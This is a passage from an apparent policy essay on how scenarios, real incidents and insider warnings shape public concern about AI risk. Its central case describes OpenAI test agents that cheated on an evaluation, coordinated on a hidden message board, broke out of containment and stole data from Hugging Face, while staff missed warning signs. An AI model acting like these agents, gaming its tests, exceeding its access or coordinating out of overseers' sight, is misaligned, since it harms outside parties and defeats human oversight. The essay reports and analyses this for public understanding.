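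One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to training grants. Another group read a ready-made story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. A third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The other experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites. Its ready-made text was a scenario from a NATO workshop about how such an attack would affect daily life.

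The researchers measured how close the problem felt to people's own lives and how much they supported action on it. The last column of the table is the difference between the two comparisons, so it is approximate. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Own story against ready-made story | Own story against unrelated writing | Ready-made story against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
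| Science funding: feels close | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Satellite attack: feels close | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Satellite attack: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The ready-made satellite scenario made the danger feel about half a standard deviation closer but barely changed what people wanted done about it. *The Day After* had a similar effect. Policy views, at least on satellites, changed much more when people wrote about their own lives. Few people have lived through a satellite attack, so it seems that lack of experience can be overcome.

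On science funding, even the personal stories had little effect on people's policy views. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that political division over the subject is part of the reason. But they also measured policy views with two questions in the first study and seven sliders in the second, so some of the difference may come from better measurement. They note that their mediation analysis cannot prove that closeness changed people's views, because they did not assign closeness at random.

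In both studies, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the subject. In the science funding study, people who knew more hardly changed their policy views. In the Harvard study, people new to the subject changed their estimates most. If this pattern holds for superintelligence, stories could change people's views more before the surge of attention in 2026 than they can now.

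### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to have given a random group of people a full-length scenario about superintelligence and checked months later whether they ranked the issue higher or did anything about it. The existing tests used headlines, single sentences, short arguments and brief stories about other harms. Nearly all measured opinions within minutes.

Such a trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask half the participants to watch the video of *AI 2027* and the other half to watch an equally long film on another subject. Three months later, they would ask everyone to name the country's most important problem, before asking anything about AI. They would then invite participants to sign a real petition and count the signatures. A third group could read the same case as a plain argument, to test whether the story itself made a difference.

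The experiment would need many participants because few people name AI unprompted. Suppose 2 percent would do so anyway and the video raises this to 4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 1,140 people in each group at the follow-up. Many people would probably stop the video early, as many viewers did on YouTube. If only half of those assigned to the video finished it, and it had no effect on anyone else, the difference would shrink to one percentage point and researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group. Even so, Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their experiments on headlines.

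A trial of this kind would still miss how stories spread through public controversy and media coverage, because it tests people separately. The controversy over *The Day After* seems to have affected even people who did not watch it, and *AI 2027* reached many people through interviews and articles. This part of a famous story's influence will always have to be judged from what happened after the story came out.

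## The Hugging Face incident: a real event in place of a scenario

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. They did little damage, but many people called the incident a "warning shot", meaning a real event of limited harm that is taken as evidence of a much larger danger. Campaigners could now tell a true story instead of an invented one. A few weeks later, a research firm added the incident to a message about AI risk that had left conservatives unconvinced, and reported that the new version made the danger plausible to them. The research was small and had no control group, and most participants first heard of the incident from the firm.

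### What happened

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced on July 16 that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which AI model the agents ran on.

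Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could exploit software weaknesses, and they were trying to cheat on the test. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke in and took information that helped them score higher. They accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

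The scale became clear in August, when OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on the test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them met on a secret message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files and set up a hierarchy to assign jobs. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

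OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the models. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) report that one internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, another found evidence of it on June 27, and an outage on the board set off a security alert on July 5. The attack came on July 11, and OpenAI took about a week to work out what had happened.

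The investigators could not review everything in their six days on site. They relied heavily on one of OpenAI's models, which had taken part in the activity, to analyse the records. OpenAI also limited them to events between June 26 and July 13 and gave them no access to the unreleased model that ran 95 percent of the agents. Their counts are probably sound, but their explanations of the agents' behaviour are less certain.

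### Reactions in July

Federal officials and lawmakers responded within two days. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models.

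Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had suggested that the National Security Agency should test such models before release. Afterward, he said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed such testing. Kingdon's account of the policy agenda would predict this response, since Warner already had a proposal.

Researchers who already worried about loss of control saw the incident as confirmation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence. Some conservatives were also receptive. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI* said that "AI doomers" would use the incident to demand more oversight, "and they have a point".

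### The case that people overstated it

The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the incident showed ordinary carelessness rather than the power of AI. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards to run the test. Dan Guido, a security expert she quotes, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, other specialists said that the attack was loud, used old techniques and should have been stopped.

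Klonick also thought OpenAI had turned an apology into an advertisement by presenting its failure as a feat of its models, shortly before its planned public share offering. She borrows the word "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that repeats an industry's grandest claims about itself. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru likewise called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", as Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* Gebru still took the incident seriously. She objected that talk of "rogue" models drew attention away from what OpenAI had done, and was surprised that nobody seemed likely to go to prison.

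Some people on social media went further and called the incident a marketing stunt. *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had failed for several days to notice its models attacking a partner, and that the police had become involved. The columnist thought any benefit from looking powerful was unlikely to outweigh the risk of a model that OpenAI could not control. Others objected that software has no intentions, and he answered that a company will not much care about that when an AI system is stealing its data.

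Klonick may be right about the carelessness, but that is not very reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to be careful with unproven systems, yet a leading company turned off safeguards and overlooked six weeks of warnings. This is evidence against their expectation, however unsophisticated the company's agents were.

Her point about remedies is stronger. A kill switch helps only after someone notices that a system needs stopping, and OpenAI noticed late. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, and liability for harm to outsiders. Booth points out that state laws did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach. California and New York require such reports only when an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

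### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the most direct evidence of how the story affects an audience. On its page about the *Swing Voter Project*, the firm says it tests "business and issue-advocacy messaging". It recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women for focus groups with a dial test, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

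The first round took place on July 28 and 29, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The script opened with AI's present problems to win trust, then moved on to catastrophe and ended with a call for regulation. Its main reason to fear a catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

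Participants supported all six of the policies in the script whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- Companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a way to switch off their AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing.
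- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

Campaigners for these policies may not need to persuade anyone that superintelligence could cause a disaster. A long halt to AI development, a harder measure, would be difficult to justify without that belief, but nobody asked the groups about it.

For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports "a sizable persuasive effect," with risks that people had dismissed as conjecture or fearmongering now seeming plausible. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they still preferred specific rules to "more regulation." Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain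 China if the United States restrained itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Participants responded to the story by naming films and television programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive* and *Star Trek*. The new script may have prompted this by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. But people made the same comparison without a script. Under Hugging Face's announcement, one reader wrote that it was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was *Terminator 3*. A reporter for Fortune (2026) likened the company's 23-page account of the attack to a "Sci-Fi novel".

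Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that such films made loss of control seem unreal. In the August groups the films apparently did no harm and may have helped, because once people believed that something of the kind had happened, a familiar film gave them a way to picture it. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, played a similar role in 1979. It opened in American cinemas twelve days before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The accident made the film look prophetic, and audiences could draw on it to picture what a worse accident might involve.

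### How far to trust the comparison

Engagious doesn't report dial scores or the number of participants, so readers can't check how large the "sizable" effect was. Focus groups are also usually too small to represent the country, and participants influence one another.

The incident was also one of several changes to the script. Engagious removed the executives, whom conservatives may have distrusted. It added the admission about science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Each change could have made the audience more receptive to what followed. Because no group in August heard the July script, the effect of the incident cannot be separated from the effects of the other changes.

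The summary does not name a sponsor, but its stated lesson, that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", reads like advice to a campaign for regulation. The firm also tested an opposing script praising AI, which by the firm's own account contained many weak arguments. If a campaign paid for the work, it would have had good reason to want an honest answer about which message works, but also some reason to publish a flattering one.

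A randomised trial could fix most of this. Researchers would give one group the executives' warnings, a second the true account of the incident, and a third the same account labelled as fiction, keeping everything else identical. The third group matters because Green and Brock found that a murder story persuaded readers about equally whether it looked like journalism or fiction. But everyone knows that murders happen, so readers could learn from the story even if it was fiction. Many people doubt that an AI system could escape, so the label might make much more difference to them.

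National polls also suggest caution. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals' concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while conservatives' fell from 45 to 44 percent. If the story does persuade conservatives, it had evidently not yet reached enough of them to raise the conservative figure.

### Why a true story can persuade when a scenario does not

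The availability heuristic is one explanation, because before 2026 the only examples of AI escaping control that people could recall came from fiction or laboratory tests. Readers can dismiss even a vivid scenario as somebody's imagination, but they cannot dismiss the incident that way because it happened.

Credibility is probably just as important. When the head of an AI company warns about AI, listeners have to decide whether he is sincere, advertising his product or seeking rules that would hurt his competitors. Vice President Vance voiced the last suspicion in September. Hugging Face, by contrast, reported a crime against itself, and did so before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Even a listener who distrusts every company in the industry can believe that the breach took place.

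A true story is also better evidence, apart from any effect on the imagination. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI agents are hard to contain even for a careful company. She expects an incident like this one within a few years with 60 percent probability if they are, and 6 percent if they are not. After it happens, Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.06) ≈ 0.53.

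Her estimate should rise from 10 to about 53 percent. A scenario should barely change it, because someone could write the same scenario whether or not agents are hard to contain. (It could still help by describing a danger she had overlooked.)

The example also shows why the dispute over carelessness matters. If Klonick is right, companies are so careless that an incident was quite likely even if agents are easy to contain. If that likelihood was 30 percent instead of 6, the sceptic's estimate rises only to 18 percent. Either way, the estimate is about containment. To conclude that AI might one day kill everyone, the sceptic would need further premises that the incident does not test, such as that a system would want to keep power and that people could not take it back.

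The breach was international news before the first round of focus groups, yet in mid-August most participants still had not heard of it. If participants changed their minds, they did so when someone turned the event into a short story and explained why it mattered. Even with a real incident, then, people still need someone to tell the story, and they have to trust that person to choose the details fairly.

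### The danger of relying on warning shots

A scenario can describe a danger before it occurs. People who are convinced only by a real incident must wait for one that is serious enough to notice but mild enough to survive. Ajeya Cotra, one of the August investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". More capable agents might leave fewer traces, as Kokotajlo also argued when he cited the incident to the Senate.

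People also have to hear about the incident. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. In April, Anthropic disclosed that it had learned of one model's unauthorised access after the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. The Hugging Face breach became public largely because it had an outside victim. The public might get no warning of a more dangerous system that stayed inside its developer's network.

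An incident can also mislead people about later systems. These agents were noisy and were trying to get the answers to a test. In both *AI 2027* and the Sable story, the AI is useful, patient and outwardly obedient for a long time before it takes over. Someone who expects loss of control to look like a break-in may feel safe as long as there are no security alerts, and may put too much faith in a kill switch.

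Limited damage can even reassure people. In 2008, the risk researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to make decisions for a simulated Mars rover. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often, apparently because the near misses had caused no harm. Someone could similarly conclude from the breach that even a runaway AI would take a few files and stop.

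### Focusing events

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect policy. He called these sudden disasters focusing events. The Hugging Face incident meets his definition only in part.

| Feature of a focusing event | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| It is sudden | Yes for the public, although OpenAI staff had seen signs since May |
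| It is rare | Yes, it was the first publicly known attack of its kind |
| It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm | It did little harm, so its importance depends on a forecast |
| The harm falls on a particular place or group | It fell on one company, and there were no injured people to demand action |
| The public and officials learn of it at about the same time | OpenAI told everyone on July 21, but many people did not hear |

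Birkland found that disasters give an opening to groups that already want change, but do not change policy by themselves. Opponents of change try to make the event look minor or exceptional. Earthquakes helped scientists and engineers who had long promoted safer building. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. In this respect AI looks more like earthquakes, since researchers and campaigners had proposals ready in July.

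Other groups proposed using open models, whose weights anyone can download, for security. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open model instead. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote this approach, Platformer reported. Many people who fear loss of control would consider this a step backwards, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

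Visible harm also makes an event harder to play down. Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* covered miles of Alaskan coast with oil, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island produced no pictures like those of the oiled coast. Regulators tightened emergency planning and operator training, but supporters of nuclear power could say that the plant had contained the worst of the accident, and the argument about the technology continued. The Hugging Face breach is closer to Three Mile Island, because the files it exposed mean little to most people and the two sides of the debate over AI risk disagree about what the failure proves.

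Congress followed up more slowly than the July bills had suggested it would. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach on September 10, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) notes that Congress had done little with a bipartisan 2024 report on AI and that even narrow technology bills had often collapsed. The delay might mean attention was already fading and something else revived it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had publicly resigned from Anthropic two days before the senators acted, and lawmakers appeared to be responding to him as well.

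## Jacob Coxon's resignation post: a warning without a scenario

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives but told no story about how that might end in disaster. Within days, his first post had more than 100 million views, far more than earlier resignations with much the same message had drawn. It is hard to say why, because several things that might have helped it spread happened at about the same time.

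### What Coxon wrote

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was not a marketing stunt.

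The blogger paddo (2026) gives the fullest account of the thread in *I Agree With Jacob*. In the third post, Coxon accused executives of choosing their words to sound sensible in the press while they "express fear privately". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be careful. In the fifth post, he objected to a private company starting the final stage of this race by itself. In the sixth, he suggested that "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" might be necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon also urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of telling themselves "it's happening anyway".

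Coxon came closest to describing a catastrophe when he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He did not explain why a system would use these abilities against people, what it would do first, or why nobody would stop it. *AI 2027* answers all three questions, but each answer makes that exact story less likely. Coxon's warning was compatible with any route to disaster, so critics had no plot twist to mock, but readers also had no sequence of events to examine.

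### What his colleagues confirmed

Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for making superintelligence pursue its developers' intended goals, and was "not clearly on track" to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

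Two other safety researchers at the company supported Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. He added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reported.

Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, while "the next decade" runs until 2036. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. (Hubinger may not think it is spread evenly.)

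Coxon's claim was about what AI developers believe. Hubinger is one of them, so he could confirm it with some authority, but that does not confirm that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have long presented their company as the more cautious of the two, so people who already fear superintelligence are probably more likely to work there. Agreement among its staff is therefore weaker evidence of that danger than agreement among the same number of unconnected experts.

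### Dario Amodei's response

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on September 13 that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on, paddo reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the day before, Amodei said the 2023 letter calling for a pause had been premature because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Ball (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei changed his view because AI had begun to help build its successors, including at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

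Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", as Amodei had proposed.

Paddo thinks Amodei agreed only with Coxon's diagnosis. Coxon suggested a temporary ban, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also did not want private companies to make this decision, while Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace as outsiders watched.

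Amodei supplied some of the detail that Coxon left out. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). This very short scenario is based on a real incident, and its disaster is far smaller than extinction.

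### How far the warning spread

| Resignation | Views | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Cited in September 2026 |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
| Mrinank Sharma | Over 14 million | About two weeks after he resigned |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million | Within two days |
| Jacob Coxon | 169 million | After five days |

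Leike had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma had led a safeguards team and wrote that the world was "in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the figures for Leike and for Sharma's first two days, and *The World Is In Peril* (Rubacek, 2026) gives the later figure for Sharma. Coxon's five-day total is about 28 times Leike's figure and 169 times Sharma's two-day figure, but only about 12 times Sharma's later one.

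X counts a view when the post appears on a logged-in user's screen, and one person can account for several views. The view count therefore can't confirm Huamani's report that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight." By September 13, the first post had 790,000 likes, or about one for every 214 views. Many of the other views probably came from people who scrolled past. The view count covers only the first post, so it doesn't show how many people reached the sixth and saw the suggested ban.

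A view count measures exposure. It cannot show whether people believed the warning, became more concerned, or still remembered it a month later.

Other signs suggested that Coxon had reached people who do not follow technology. The celebrity news site TMZ covered his interview with Anderson Cooper (TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026)). The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, recalls that a friend who reports on the arts asked her in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Although Forlini covers AI, no AI warning had come up in that chat before.

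### The one-sentence statement of 2023

People inside the industry had given plain warnings before Coxon did. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Altman, Amodei and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

The statement made headlines, and that November the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park. But the statement seems to have had little lasting effect on the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout the period. Two years later, people in five countries still ranked AI low among their concerns.

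The signatories of the 2023 statement were far more eminent than Coxon, and they also offered no mechanism or story. A plain statement from insiders is therefore not enough to hold the public's attention. One difference is that the 2023 statement accused nobody and its signatories could keep building AI, while Coxon named two companies and quit one of them. That gave journalists a conflict to report and a person to interview, so his posts had some elements of a story even though they didn't describe a future scenario.

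### Why this warning spread

Axios' *Scoop* reported that Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares made him more credible, but it cannot explain the initial surge, because his post already had over 115 million views when Axios published the interview.

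Paddo credits Coxon's colleagues with most of the attention the post received. Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for two years, and their companies had usually stayed silent. This time, a senior employee agreed and gave a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also reported that the warning became "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's reply. But colleagues are more likely to answer a post that is already spreading, so the attention may partly have caused the replies. An hourly record of views before and after Hubinger's reply would help separate the two effects.

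Coxon told WIRED that it was "basically a question of timing", according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He pointed to recent cases of AI agents escaping from tests. Forlini likewise thinks the Hugging Face breach gave people a tangible example of AI going wrong. If so, Coxon could leave out the mechanism because many readers already had a real event in mind. But most participants in the August focus groups had not heard of the breach, so it may have mattered more to the journalists and researchers who first spread his posts than to the wider public.

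AI had also made visible progress that week. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (2026), one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, less than two weeks after the model's training began. This probably impressed people in the field more than it did Crow's followers.

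Lichtenberg emphasises politics. Polls showed that opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. People who already resent an industry may be readier to believe the worst about it, and politicians from both parties responded to Coxon within about two days. But people can be angry about electricity bills without fearing extinction. Sharma also resigned just as opinion was turning, and his letter spread much less.

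In July, after the breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning about AI that improves itself. Both warnings came from people more senior than Coxon, at nearly the same time and in the same political climate, but Forlini thought Coxon's might be the first to reach the mainstream. Timing alone is therefore a poor explanation for the attention he received. Coxon's language was blunter than Pachocki's, he had resigned, and he had prepared for press attention. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, paddo notes.

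### Cascades and luck

Mowshowitz thinks people had already begun to admit their fears and that Coxon "turned that cascade into an avalanche". In a preference cascade, people hide an unpopular belief until they hear enough others express it. Suppose there are ten worried researchers. One will speak regardless, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. But if the second researcher needs to hear from two people, only the first ever speaks. A small change in one person's threshold can therefore silence nine people who are just as worried as before. This fits Grace's suggestion that people who risk embarrassment by speaking early make it easier for others to follow.

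Lichtenberg describes a less flattering possibility, an availability cascade, in which a claim seems plausible because people keep hearing it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea, did not assume that the claim must be false. Because both true and false warnings can spread this way, 169 million views do not make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

Both kinds of cascade may have happened, but to different people. Amodei had already put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent in 2025, and many employees had signed the July letter, so they did not get their fears from Coxon's thread, though many members of the public may have.

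Luck can matter a lot when people copy each other. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download those they liked. The researchers divided some of them into eight separate groups and showed them how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song could be a hit in one group and fail in another. If the same is true of posts on X, Coxon's might have reached far fewer people on another evening.

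Giving up shares did not initially cause the attention to Coxon's post. The breach, his colleagues' replies and the press coverage all probably added to it, but a single event isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

### The charge that it was marketing

Trent wrote that Anthropic already had a marketing department, "called 'existential risk'". When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Critics who suspected that the warnings were marketing could point to the timing, since Hubinger's reply came weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion.

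This explains Coxon's behaviour badly, because he left before he could profit from Anthropic's shares and accused the company of acting irresponsibly. It does not explain Hubinger's much better, since few companies would choose to advertise that they have no plan for controlling their main product. The fear also extends beyond people who sell AI. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

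In October, Anthropic's share offering documents listed the end of humanity among the company's risks, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, so this was not simply publicity. But lawyers also list remote dangers to protect a company from lawsuits, so the disclosure is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

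In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political commentator Karpf (2026) makes a stronger objection. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Someone can sincerely fear a technology and still propose rules that suit his own company. Coxon's objection to private companies deciding for everyone is similar.

### The charge that he offered no proof

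The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and thought this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed no non-public information or specific wrongdoing. Forlini asked for emails, screenshots and examples, and complained that Coxon had proposed no legislation.

Forlini overlooked the temporary ban in Coxon's sixth post, although Coxon gave it only a phrase, which is far less than a bill. By asking for documents, Forlini also missed much of Coxon's point. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He objected to a strategy that the companies openly defend, so there may have been no secret to expose.

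But if Coxon knew of no hidden danger, his job gave him little evidence that outsiders lacked. People had more reason to trust his account of the mood inside the companies than to treat his forecast as better than anyone else's.

### The charge that it was insider culture

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the fear comes from a Silicon Valley belief that AI will either save the world or destroy it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), he argues that the real danger comes from agents that have hacking tools and weak safeguards and run for days without supervision. He says companies could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

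Newport may be right about where the belief came from, but the belief could still be true. His claim about revenue is doubtful. OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by 2028, which would have to work unsupervised for long periods. The mathematical result announced on the day Coxon resigned is some evidence against low limits on what these models can do.

Newport still wants Congress to consider acting, because he thinks agents with such tools will inevitably cause harm. He disagrees with Coxon mostly about extinction, but both think companies should stop racing to make these systems more powerful.

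### Two warnings that did tell stories

In February 2026, seven months before Coxon's thread, the essay *Something Big Is Happening* by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer drew tens of millions of views on X. It was mostly about work. Shumer wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job, because he could describe a program in plain English and come back hours later to find it finished. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worried about the coronavirus and most were making plans as usual.

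The comparison to Covid helped readers grasp exponential growth, which people tend to underestimate, because they had lived through an example. But the comparison works only if Shumer's warning would also come true, which is what he needed to show. People remember the warnings about Covid because they came true, and many other early warnings have been false alarms. His account of his own job was better evidence, since readers could try the same tools themselves. He also advised them to start using AI seriously and save some money.

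Shumer's success shows that a warning about AI could reach a huge audience before the Hugging Face breach. It also fits the test finding that messages about jobs appeal to more people than messages about extinction. Coxon then reached more people than Shumer with the theme that had done worst in that test, although the test measured what people found compelling, not what they would share.

The same month, Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI replaces so many office workers that spending collapses and unemployment passes 10 percent. Shares in several companies it mentioned fell on the next trading day, and financial journalists partly blamed the memo. Tariff news also unsettled the market that day, so the memo's effect is uncertain.

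Even if Citrini's story moved prices, that would not show that investors believed it, because a trader who thinks it is nonsense may still sell if he expects others to. But Citrini's readers could act within seconds, alone and in their own interest. Coxon asked his fellow researchers to demand different conditions and gave everyone else nothing obvious to do.

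## What voters, Congress and state legislatures did

In the month after Jacob Coxon's posts of September 2026, polls found that large majorities worried about AI and favoured regulating it, but almost nobody named it as the country's biggest problem. Dozens of members of Congress called for action. By early December they had produced several serious bills, but none had become law. Three states had laws on the most powerful AI systems, all passed before the surge in attention. Voters had the most direct say in local ballots on data centres, where the main complaints were about electricity bills, water and pollution.

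### Concern in the autumn polls

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Eighty-six percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent would not.

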